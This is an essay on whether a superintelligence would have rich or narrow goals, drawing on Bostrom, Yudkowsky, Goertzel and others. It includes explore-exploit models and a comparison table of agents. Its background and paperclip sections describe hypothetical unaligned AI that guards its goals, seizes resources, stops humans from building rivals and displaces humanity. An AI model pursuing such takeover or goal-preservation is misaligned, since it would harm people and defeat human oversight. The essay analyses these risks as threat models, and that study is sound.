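# Would a superintelligence have interesting goals, and what does the answer do to forecasts of existential risk?

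## The question and the background it needs

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at practically every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one. Much of the writing on AI risk asks whether such a system might take control of the future away from people. Less of it asks what the system would then do with that future. Some writers expect a superintelligence to be curious and to keep rethinking its aims, while others expect it to want things that people would find empty. How bad it would be for AI to replace humanity depends partly on which view is right.

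In one possible future, humans are gone and machines spread through the galaxy as a varied civilisation. They study the stars they reach, make things for the pleasure of it, split into cultures and change their minds. In another, humans are also gone and machines spread just as far, with equal engineering skill, but they turn everything they reach into copies of one small object.

The deaths of everyone alive would be a catastrophe in either future, and someone who cares only whether humans survive will rate the two equally. But many people would find something to value in the first and nothing in the second. A forecast that gives a single probability for "AI replaces humanity" doesn't distinguish between them. Two forecasters could both put that probability at 20% and still disagree enormously about how much would be lost, because each has a different future in mind. So a forecaster has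 reason to ask which future is likelier, and that depends on what goals the machines would have.

### Intelligence and goals

The definition of superintelligence above follows philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do things no single person can, but it doesn't qualify either because it isn't integrated enough to count as one intellect.

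An agent's goals can be final, meaning it wants them for their own sake, or instrumental, meaning it wants them only because they help with something else. Bostrom noted in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out tax returns, yet people do it to avoid trouble and get on with what they care about. It is often hard to tell the two kinds of goal apart by watching an agent. A student who reads chemistry until three in the morning may love chemistry or may have an exam. It can be just as hard to tell why a machine explores, and one of the main points in dispute is whether curiosity would be an end or only a means for a superintelligence.

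Bostrom's 2012 paper defends two theses about goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal, and he argues that this skill can serve any goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating pi to ever more decimal places. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

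To consider whether an intelligent agent could have seemingly senseless goals, Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis concerns only planning, and the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, he argues, even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He concludes that nobody may simply assume a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom. Scientific curiosity is the first example he lists.

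The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and a possible mind may still be very unlikely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel stresses this difference in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. He remarks that thermodynamics also permits a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, yet nobody worries about it. He wants to know which goals very intelligent minds would have in practice. Bostrom thinks it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one with humanlike values, but this is a further claim that needs its own support.

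Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same instrumental ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such agents to drivers bound for different towns, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it survives and keeps that goal, although writers disagree about how firmly a superintelligence would hold on to a narrow goal. More intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy will also help the agent.

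These reasons apply even to goals that look modest. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check the count, and Bostrom points out that it would keep checking as long as no other action looked better to it. He also notes that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks an easy way to gather resources or faces strong rivals. Goertzel is sceptical of this whole line of reasoning. He compares the thesis to a dog's expectation that the super-dogs of the future will want sex, meat and running around in fields, and he objects that nobody knows what share of the minds likely to exist would have these instrumental goals.

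If Bostrom is right, the two futures would look much alike for a long time. The machines in both would study physics, build probes and spread, so an observer could not infer from this research that either group valued science for its own sake.

### Takeover and existential risk

An unaligned AI is one whose makers failed to match its final goals to what they, or humanity, want. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the future against human wishes. An unaligned AI may be too weak to take over, so the worry is about AI that is both unaligned and strong, whether or not it hates humans. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about a hundred strange things, or ten million, none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's humans happy and free. It would have uses for the resources people live on, and it would want to stop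 people from building a rival. A successor is an AI or AI civilisation that replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future, whether through such a takeover or by gentler means.

Whether the arrival of a successor would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what "existential" means. The term "existential risk" goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't mention human beings, and the omission seems to be deliberate. In an FAQ quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *existential risk*, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford explains that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*.

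Machines that people built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life themselves. If they outlasted humans, human extinction alone would not satisfy the first part of the definition. Whether the definition was met would then depend on the second part, how much of the potential had survived, and that would depend on the machines' goals.

It is not quite clear where a badly programmed superintelligence belongs in Bostrom's own classification of disasters. He lists it under "bangs", which are sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. But the superintelligence is by stipulation intelligent, and it originated on Earth. Two of his other categories seem to fit at least as well. A "shriek"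 is a future that gets beyond the human condition but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly all of what people value. To apply either label, a forecaster has to judge what is desirable.

### From Moravec to Yudkowsky

Earlier writers on machine successors worried less about this. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and saw no great tragedy in their taking over. He thought evolutionary competition would eventually push human and machine minds towards the same efficient forms, so the period of human-like minds would be brief anyway. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a terrible war between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Although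 Moravec was hopeful and de Garis frightened, both assumed the successors would be minds in a recognisable sense, whose existence might be worth something.

Yudkowsky was hopeful at first. Goertzel, who dealt with him in those years, remembers him as more excited than frightened, and quotes an essay Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. In it, Yudkowsky extrapolated computing trends to date the great transition to 2021, and added that he would like to get there sooner. In 1997 he was arguing that a superintelligence would be moral. He disowned that argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay about his own mistakes. In a companion piece, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dates the break to when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, a system that steers the world towards the outcomes it ranks highly, whatever those are.

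By 2003 Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both using paperclips to make the point. Yudkowsky mentioned them on a mailing list that March, and Bostrom presented his paper that summer. It is unclear who thought of the example first. Bostrom's 2012 paper and 2014 book then set out the position in academic form. Goertzel finds nearly all the book's big ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier writing, though he credits Bostrom with rigour and many of the details.

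### The two paperclip maximisers

A paperclip maximiser is the standard example of a very capable agent whose final goal is worthless to people. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives it an exact definition. The agent scores each possible history of the universe by the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, and always picks the action that it expects to score highest. If there are *n* paperclips and the first lasts *t*₁ seconds, the second *t*₂ and so on, the score is

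*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ.

One paperclip that lasts ten seconds is worth as much to this agent as ten that last one second each. Since the score is a plain sum, the trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first, so the agent never has enough paperclips and never gains by making something else for variety.

In the familiar story of how such a thing might come to exist, a factory owner orders an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it obeys too well. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains an early version with programmers instead of a factory owner. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. AI researchers call this an outer alignment failure, in which people specify the wrong goal and the machine pursues it.

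In the other story, the developers train an AI to do something sensible, perhaps just to follow human orders safely, and nobody asks it for paperclips. Training shapes behaviour, and while the system is weak and has few options, many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. The AI may end up with a goal that nobody would have thought to write down. Later, when the system has far more power, it looks for the arrangement of matter that satisfies this goal with the fewest resources. That arrangement happens to be a tiny molecular shape, something like a paperclip, and the system makes as many as it can. This is an inner alignment failure. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, reports that Yudkowsky says this is what he originally meant.

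Yudkowsky complained only in 2022, on Twitter, that the usual reading was a misunderstanding. This baffled some of his own readers, and one contributor to the online discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* wondered why he had waited a decade to object. It matters which story a critic has in mind. Another contributor dismissed the factory story, arguing that no one will build a paperclip maximiser. A more careful order might also prevent that disaster. Neither point addresses the second story, in which the developers gave a good order and the resulting goal may be arbitrarily complicated. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun questions how bleak the factory story is, because he suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be surprisingly rich.

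### The rich-goals view and the narrow-goals view

People who fear paperclip maximisers need not object to strange successors. *Cosmopolitan value*, an encyclopedia entry written from their side, accepts a galactic civilisation of non-organic beings who enjoy their daily lives in ways no human would understand. Their objection to a paperclip maximiser is that it would not build such a civilisation. So the two sides differ mainly in what they predict.

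On the rich-goals view, advanced AI would probably value variety, discovery or experience in ways people could recognise as worthwhile. Goertzel argues that humans engineer and teach actual AI systems, so nobody should treat the goals of those systems or their descendants as a random draw from all possible goals. He also favours David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence, in which a mind develops by reorganising itself and outgrowing what it was, rather than by maximising a fixed reward. Such a mind would be unlikely to cover the galaxy with copies of a single object.

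On the narrow-goals view, an advanced AI would probably have goals, simple or complicated, whose fulfilment people would find empty. The human taste for novelty, play and company comes from a particular evolutionary history, and a machine with a different history has no special reason to share it. The machine would explore and learn with superhuman skill, but only as long as that served its goals. Even with millions of goals, it might create a future containing almost nothing that people would care about.

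## What interesting and open-minded goals could mean

The words "interesting", "rich" and "open-minded" are too broad, and people often treat an argument that a superintelligence would have goals of one such kind as an argument that it would have goals of every such kind. For example, someone could fairly call a machine's goals "interesting" if it had ten million strange ones, even if a human would find nothing to enjoy in the world it made.

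Most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish five properties. A goal may be complicated to state, or fulfilling it may produce a varied world. An agent may want novelty for its own sake, be ready to revise its final goals, or sympathise with the goals of others. An agent can have one of these properties without having the next.

### Five properties and how they come apart

A goal is complicated if no short description captures it. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. Here the job is to take any possible history of the universe and return the score the agent would give it. If *U* is that scoring rule, then

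*K*(*U*) = the length of the shortest program that computes *U*.

Changing the programming language changes a goal's measured complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the goal. A paperclip maximiser's rule is short, apart from the definition of a paperclip. *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, uses this measure to state the thesis that human values are too complicated for a few simple rules to sum up.

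A complicated goal can have a monotonous result. Suppose someone tosses a coin a trillion times and builds a machine to make as many copies as it can of that exact sequence of heads and tails. The sequence almost certainly has no short description, so the goal takes about a trillion bits to state, yet the machine would fill the galaxy with copies of one object. Similarly, *Complexity of value* suggests that an agent with every human value except novelty might have people replay a single best experience for ever. Conversely, a short goal, such as "make as many different kinds of object as possible", can produce enormous variety.

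A goal has a varied fulfilment if the world that best satisfies it contains many different kinds of things. An agent with such a goal need not like new things. For example, a collector who wants one specimen of every possible beetle will end up with a varied collection, but once it is complete, the collector will happily look after it for a billion years without discovering anything else.

A preference for novelty means wanting new experiences or insights for their own sake. What counts as new depends on what came before, so you can't tell from an inventory of the world whether such an agent has what it wants. John David Pressman's *Varieties of Doom* gives the example of missing summer in winter and winter in summer. A scoring rule that expresses this kind of wish must depend on the order of events as well as the amounts of things.

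Such an agent could still refuse ever to change its final goals. A machine whose final goal is to prove new theorems has a reason to protect that goal, because it would prove fewer theorems if it came to prefer gardening. An agent is ready to revise its final goals if some argument, discovery or experience could lead it to knowingly accept different ones, even though it could have prevented the change. Changing only its plans for achieving the same final goals doesn't count as revising them.

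An agent isn't open-minded just because something changes its goals. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software. A program that oversees Peer's mind gives him a new vocation at random intervals. He has spent sixty-seven years on the human brain, written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. Now he has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Peer's goals change more than most people's do, but he gave up opera because the program changed his vocation, without finding a reason to prefer table legs.

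Even an agent that revises its goals for reasons may take no interest in anybody else. It could think its way from paperclips to staples, or from kindness to cruelty. Sympathy, as this section uses the word, is what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, calls niceness: the agent gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. One simple way to write this is

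*U* = *O* + *w* × *P*,

where *O* measures how well a future suits the agent's own tastes, *P* measures how well it satisfies everyone else's preferences, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to others. A sympathetic agent has *w* above zero. Good behaviour doesn't prove that it does, since an agent with *w* at zero may also keep its promises if it fears punishment or wants to trade.

Sympathetic agents can have very dull tastes. Carlsmith imagines people who are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, and who mostly want to spend their money on making paperclips. He sees no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. But if they honestly earned control of most of the future's resources and turned nearly everything within reach into paperclips, he would call it a catastrophic waste, even if everyone else kept a secure and ample home. He would still consider it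 a very different kind of wrong from murder. So an AI might be safe to live beside and still leave most of the galaxy empty of anything people value.

### Some hard cases

Bostrom discusses an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Its goal is about as short as a goal can be. Its output is always new only in the thin sense that the digits never settle into a repeating cycle. A few lines of code can generate all of them, and one page looks much like another to a human reader. *God Mode is Boring*, an essay on what makes things interesting, compares a nursery rhyme, which is dull because the listener can predict it after a few bars, with the screech of a dial-up modem, which carries a great deal of information and is equally dull. The digits of pi are more like the modem's screech than the nursery rhyme.

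Many people will find an AI that maximises music less bleak than one that maximises paperclips, but the result depends on how it counts music. If it counts hours, it should find the sound that qualifies as music and takes the fewest resources to produce, and play that everywhere. If it counts separate pieces, it might only write endless tunes that differ by one note. *God Mode is Boring* argues that a world with only one kind of music would be dystopian even if the music were pleasant. To avoid that, the AI would need a goal that rewarded different kinds of music, but that goal, like the other two, wouldn't require anyone to listen.

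A music maximiser built the first way has the same structure as the paperclip maximiser. It doesn't want novelty, revise its goals or care what others want. If its future still seems a little better, that is because people love music and don't love paperclips. None of the five properties measures this overlap between its goal and human taste, but the rich-goals view depends on it because that view predicts goals that people could recognise as worthwhile.

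*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the reverse case, a mind with plenty of complexity and hardly any overlap. Its example is an AI that wants 200 different things, none of them humanlike. The AI cares about symmetry, though not as people understand it. It wants code to use memory elegantly because that instinct once helped it pursue another goal, and training left the instinct in place after the AI outgrew that goal. The other 198 wants are just as odd, and some concern the AI itself or its sensor data. The AI combines all of its wants into one score and picks the actions with the highest expected score.

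Whether this produces a varied world depends on arithmetic that the example leaves open. Suppose each want pays a constant number of points per unit of resources, so that

score = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*₂₀₀*x*₂₀₀,

where *x*₁ is the amount of resources spent on the first want and *a*₁ is its rate of return. If symmetry pays three points per tonne of matter and everything else pays two or less, the AI does best by spending every tonne on symmetry. Two hundred wants then give a world with one kind of thing in it. If the returns diminish, so that the billionth tonne spent on symmetry earns much less than the first, the AI will spread its resources around. Even so, the result may be two hundred kinds of thing, each in astronomical numbers.

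As described, this AI doesn't want novelty either, and it would turn down an offer to become a happier mind because happiness would use resources it wants for other things. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't present this AI as a forecast. They expect the preferences of real AIs to be "wildly complex", and they allow that an AI might have goals about its own internal state or even about which goals it has. A taste for new experience could be one of the 200 wants, but it would have to compete with the other 199.

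The last case is a human total utilitarian, who judges a future by its total welfare, usually counted as pleasure minus pain. Carlsmith points out that someone who took this view strictly, and had enough power, would look a lot like a paperclip maximiser. The best use of matter would be whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per atom, which people in this debate call hedonium. Living human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so this person would replace them. The utilitarian cares about what others feel, but gives no independent weight to their wish to stay alive. Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives a similar example, in which an agent cares about happiness but not freedom, and its ideal outcome is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

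*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* reports that some effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, rate futures with hedonium as highly positive. *God Mode is Boring* takes the other side, comparing a hundred thousand monks in permanent bliss with a galaxy full of politics, love, art, war and slavery. It suggests, without survey evidence, that most people would prefer the galaxy to exist, even if they wouldn't choose to live there. The disagreement at least shows that a monotonous future can contain something many people care about, which is harder to say of a future full of paperclips.

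The table gives each agent's goals for its spare resources, as the examples usually describe them.

| Agent | Complicated goal | Varied world | Wants novelty | Revises final goals | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator of pi | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paperclip maximiser | No | No | No | No | No |
| Music maximiser | Somewhat | Only if kinds of music count | No | No | No |
| AI with 200 strange wants | Yes | Depends on returns | Not as described | No | No |
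| Strict utilitarian | Depends on how long a definition of pleasure is | No | No | Perhaps | With feelings, not wishes |
| People who like paperclips | No | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

### The kind of novelty people want

Almost anything can count as new, so novelty needs a closer look. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities, and explores what a good sense of boredom would object to. It should let us keep breathing for decades without tiring of it, but stop us from playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever. Making the pixels a slightly different colour on each run wouldn't change this, since the player would still be doing the same thing.

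His answer sorts activities by level. Activities like breathing and cell division are at the bottom. They support everything else, and they allow so few variations that repetition is unavoidable. The top level consists of habits, such as thinking or changing one's beliefs to fit the evidence, that are general enough to stay fixed while leaving immense room for variety below them. A physicist who grew bored with evidence and decided to believe whatever people post on the message board 4chan would not have a richer life. People should look for novelty at the levels in between, in their choice of problems, games, stories and companions.

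In that middle range, something is new if it teaches a lesson that the person's earlier insights don't already cover, which a different shade of pixel doesn't do. *Complex Novelty* gives the example of a Rubik's Cube. A beginner who solves one may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, or that some positions are impossible to reach. A second scrambled Cube, or a bigger one, is still fun but has less to teach. Learning uses up novelty, but it also brings harder problems within reach. Yudkowsky thinks the supply of worthwhile problems grows faster than a mind could exhaust it, though he admits that his argument for this is inconclusive.

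Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys its games because each one looks different. When it gains the ability to watch its own program run, it sees the same routine score the positions, sort the moves and start again every time. Whether its life is full of novelty therefore depends on the level at which it is described. He suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt this top-level routine from boredom, as people exempt breathing. He also thinks nobody should tire of caring about conscious minds rather than paperclips. On his account, then, an ideal novelty-seeking agent would keep its deepest values steady, and a taste for new insight wouldn't make it more willing to revise its final goals.

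One commenter proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with what they do only as a means to something else. This would explain why they don't get bored with breathing, or even with driving, which is complicated. But it doesn't explain why nobody should tire of caring about their friends, since friends are not usually a means to something else.

### Interesting to whom?

In this account, "varied" has no definite meaning until someone decides when two things count as the same. If a game level is played a thousand times, each time in a slightly different shade, a mind that treats shade as important counts a thousand experiences, while a mind that ignores it counts one.

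Yudkowsky applies this to aliens. If they drew finer distinctions than people do, they might be absorbed by changes of shade, and their civilisation would seem endlessly repetitive to humans. Humans would presumably seem restless to them, always dropping an activity before trying most of its variations. Aliens with a coarser standard might look at one day in one human life and see no reason to look at another. Those aliens would seem chaotic to people, abandoning games before they got good at them. Each side would enjoy the other's art only if the two standards were close.

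The same problem arises among humans, who differ in what they find interesting. An early commenter on the essay asked whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or only his own. The commenter noted that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that when they want a new car, it is often for status rather than to learn from it. Another reader contrasted people who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the next *Final Fantasy*. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see himself carving one table leg if it taught him something. A reader asked whether he wouldn't go on to carve four, so as to have a table. Another commenter found an eternity of proving useless theorems more horrifying than an eternity of bliss.

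These remarks come from people who chose to join an argument, and they show only that tastes differ. A defender replied that lives that look repetitive from a distance change a lot from year to year, and that almost anyone would find a world as static as one game level unbearable. Ordinary behaviour gives this some support. *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity* quotes Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, asking how much you would pay to see a typical film and how much to see it a hundred times. Few people would pay a hundred times as much. *God Mode is Boring* calls interestingness a luxury good, though, because someone in agony wants only for the agony to stop.

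Yudkowsky can accept much of this, since he says his account is about how boredom should work in the long run and that the brain probably works differently. But because the account depends on his own view of how boredom should work, it can't be a neutral test of whether a machine's goals are interesting. A forecaster would do better to use a looser test that the bowler and the theorem-prover could both accept. Both would probably reject a galaxy of paperclips, though they might well disagree about hedonium.

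### Rich means and rich ends

A machine civilisation could look interesting by almost any human standard and still have a goal like the paperclip maximiser's. An agent has rich means if its methods are varied and inventive, and rich ends if it wants varied and inventive activity for its own sake. A simple goal can require rich means, as in Go, where a child can learn the goal in minutes but players have spent thousands of years working on strategies for achieving it.

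Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) lists things people might hope to find in a successor to humanity. Some, such as the study of physics, come with nearly any goal, as instrumental convergence would predict, but art and music may not appear at all. Alexander suspects that much art exists because people like to show off to one another, and that music is a spandrel, an accidental by-product of how the human brain works. An AI with a different design might have no impulse to make either, and strong pressure towards a single goal could remove these impulses from an AI that had them.

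Nearly any capable machine would do science, so a better test of its final goals is which activities it would continue after they stopped being useful. A paperclip maximiser that had learned everything relevant to paperclips would have no reason to continue with physics, while a mind that loved physics would keep going. People might still value the paperclip maximiser's science while it lasted, much as they admire a cathedral whose builders cared only about their wages.

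## Whether curiosity and boredom would be ends or only means

One reason to expect a superintelligence to love discovery is that it could hardly have become superintelligent without discovering things. The argument goes like this:

1. A very capable agent has to explore, because it can't know in advance which facts and methods will turn out to matter.
2. Exploring well takes curiosity, which draws a mind towards what it doesn't know, and boredom, which drives it away from what it has used up.
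3. So a very capable agent will be curious and easily bored.

People who make this argument usually also want to conclude that such an agent would fill the future with varied and inventive activity. That follows only if the agent keeps exploring after exploration stops being useful.

Hardly anyone disputes that a capable agent has to explore. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares even allow that if a mind had to choose between delight in discovery and total indifference to the unknown, it would do well to give itself the delight. Otherwise it might die of some fact it had never bothered to learn. But they call this a false dilemma. Curiosity is one way to get a certain job done, and a mind could do the same job by estimating what a piece of knowledge would be worth and going after it whenever the estimate exceeds the cost. The standard name for this estimate is the value of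 information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it acts:

value of information = expected result of learning first and then acting − expected result of acting now.

An obvious objection is that nobody can estimate the value of a complete surprise in advance, such as the treasure someone finds by digging up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's sense of which oddities are worth investigating comes from what proved useful to their ancestors. A squawking noise in the bathroom makes anyone curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and a hand that is still attached to its wrist in the morning doesn't interest them at all. A mind without feelings could learn from the same cases to always investigate squawks, to investigate discoloured ground when that takes little effort, and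 to adjust this policy as results come in. It might even do better than people, whose curiosity is much older than science. People long accepted that Thor threw the lightning, while the mathematics of the real explanation, which is far more useful, tends to bore students.

This is a good reply to the claim that exploring requires curiosity and boredom, but it doesn't show that any particular AI would lack them. Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the likeliest way for a superintelligence to do this work, though not certain. They are more confident of a weaker claim, that AIs won't care about specifically human curiosity.

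### How long exploring pays

To show where pure calculation could lead, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, with tastier cheesecake counting for more. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one galaxy on experiments over its first million years, never making the same cheesecake twice, until further improvements were negligible. Then it would turn all the other galaxies into the best recipe it had found and eat that until the end of time, knowing that a human would be bored but not caring.

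A simple model shows why the switch can come so early. Suppose the agent eats one cheesecake per turn for *T* turns. The quality of each new recipe is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, one tasting reveals it, and it never changes. The agent tries *n* recipes and then repeats the best. Each trial is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of *n* recipes has an expected quality of *n*/(*n* + 1), so the expected total is

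*n*/2 + (*T* − *n*) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives the best number of trials:

*n* + 1 = √(2(*T* + 1)).

For a million turns, *n* is about 1,413, so the agent explores for 0.14% of the time and then repeats itself for the rest. Its average quality over the whole run is about 0.9986. An agent that tried something new on every turn would average 0.5, which is no better than always using the first recipe.

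The agent needn't fix the number of trials in advance, because it can work out the value of information as it goes. Suppose its best recipe so far scores 0.9 and a million turns remain. A new recipe has a 10% chance of being better, by an average of 0.05 if it is, so the expected gain is 0.005 per turn, or about 5,000 points in total. A random recipe averages 0.5, so the trial loses only 0.4 points on average, and the agent should explore. Once its best recipe scores 0.9995, another trial has an expected gain of about an eighth of a point over a million turns and an expected loss of about half a point, so the agent should stop.

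The break-even quality is near 0.999, which takes about a thousand trials to find. With only a hundred turns left, the agent would settle for 0.91. *In Praise of Boredom* raises the possibility that people tolerate repetition better as they age because they too have less time left to use what they discover.

All this assumes that a good recipe stays good. Suppose instead that the world resets every so often, giving every recipe a new random quality, so the agent has to start again. The table shows the best plan for different intervals between resets.

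| Turns between resets | Best number of trials | Share of time spent exploring | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 19 | 9.5% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | 0.999 |

With a reset every 200 turns, the agent makes about 95,000 trials in a million turns, and it never stops exploring. So the cheesecake story holds only if the world eventually stops changing. A commenter on *Against Against Boredom*, an essay that objects to editing boredom out of people, similarly argues that an agent can safely find the highest peak and stop there only if the landscape is fixed, and that the dinosaurs' landscape wasn't. The laws of physics don't seem to change, and an AI's tastes don't have to either. Rivals that keep adapting are a more likely source of lasting change. But even with a reset every 200 turns, the agent spends more than 90%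 of its time repeating itself, and it explores only to find better cheesecake.

The model also assumes that quality has a ceiling, so once a recipe scores 0.999, hardly anything is left to gain. If there is no ceiling and each extra point of quality makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer, an agent with a million turns should spend about 84,000 of them, or 8%, on trials. If instead doubling the quality makes a recipe only four times rarer, the agent should explore for a third of the time. The share of time spent exploring therefore depends heavily on how common outstanding discoveries are, although in each of these cases the agent eventually stops exploring.

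In the original model, an agent that expects to eat about 2 × 10¹⁸ cheesecakes should spend one galaxy in a billion on exploring. A billion galaxies would supply vastly more cheesecakes than that, so if quality has a ceiling, Yudkowsky and Soares allot a larger share to experimentation than the model recommends.

Solved games suggest how exploration might end. Computers have worked out perfect play for many chess endgames, and although the moves often baffle people, nobody needs to search those positions again. Mathematics may leave more to explore, because no general procedure can settle every mathematical question, so even a paperclip maximiser might never run out of problems that bear on paperclips. However, it would need answers only to the particular cases it met, and it would leave a problem alone if solving it meant giving up more paperclips than the answer was likely to bring.

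### Boredom as a by-product of having goals

Tim Tyler, who repeatedly argued with Yudkowsky about this online, thinks that nearly any goal will produce boredom. Agents often fail because they get stuck doing one thing. An agent that needs to do science or build spaceships will therefore learn to move on when an activity stops being useful, without anyone programming boredom into it. Tyler describes boredom as a natural signal that you have exhausted the local opportunities.

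This seems right as a claim about behaviour. The cheesecake eater drops its search when searching stops being useful, and someone could fairly call that boredom. But such boredom does little to guarantee an interesting future. Tyler's own example is a gold-mining machine that would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes, and endless digging is just the kind of future that the narrow-goals view predicts.

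Yudkowsky disagrees with Tyler about what human boredom adds to efficient exploration. In *In Praise of Boredom* he accepts that every agent must divide its effort between looking for better methods and using the best one it has. A paperclip maximiser would put a lot of effort into research at first and less as the returns fell, while always making its paperclips by the best method it knew. It might explore largely by theory, without trying things out. People, by contrast, want a steady supply of new insight even when that isn't the most efficient way to explore.

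Tyler also argues that the exploring phase would last a very long time, since learning how to spread through a galaxy takes experiments on a galactic scale. That may be so, but a phase can last millions of years and still be a tiny share of the total time. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, an online discussion of one of Yudkowsky's essays, a participant asks how a paperclip maximiser that had mastered fusion, space travel and dismantling planets could be dull. But these abilities are means to its goal, and they don't make the goal itself any richer.

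Yudkowsky claims that the vast majority of possible goal-maximising agents would explore for a while and then exploit the best option they had found. A commenter in the same discussion raises another objection, which is harder to answer, by asking how he is counting. Evolution doesn't pick at random from all possible minds, and a mind that explores for ever may be easier to produce than one that stops after a while, because stopping requires a way of knowing when to stop.

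An agent might also be able to keep a habit of exploring without doing badly. In the model, an agent that always spent 5% of its turns on new recipes would average about 0.975 over a million turns, compared with 0.9986 for the best plan. Dropping the habit would still be more efficient.

### Boredom as machinery against loops

Pressman expects working agents to have boredom for a more mechanical reason. A language model generates each small piece of text based on the ones before it, so once it repeats itself, it becomes more likely to do so again and can get stuck on a single word. Pressman infers that any agent built on such a model will need a way to detect and break loops. He suggests that human boredom may be much the same mechanism working on several timescales, or a drive to explore more when learning slows down. He grants that people wouldn't find every version of boredom valuable.

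*Against Against Boredom* has a toy model of how such a drive could help. An agent estimates *V*, the number of future states it could reach, and acts to increase it. How it feels at each step is

*R* = change in *V* + *c*,

where *c* is a constant. At a local peak, where every small step makes things worse, *V* stops changing and the agent feels only *c*. If *c* is positive it will be content there for ever, and if *c* is negative it will suffer. The essay suggests that evolution gave humans a strongly negative *c* because creatures that couldn't bear to stay put did better. It compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that deliberately makes some bad moves so as not to get trapped on a low hill.

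But boredom of this kind helps only some minds. An ideal planner that compares whole plans of equal length adds *c* the same number of times to each, so *c* can't affect its choice. The constant does affect an agent that reacts to how it feels now and can't foresee what it would gain by moving on. A superintelligence wouldn't be an ideal planner either, but the further ahead it could see, the less it would need boredom to make it do so.

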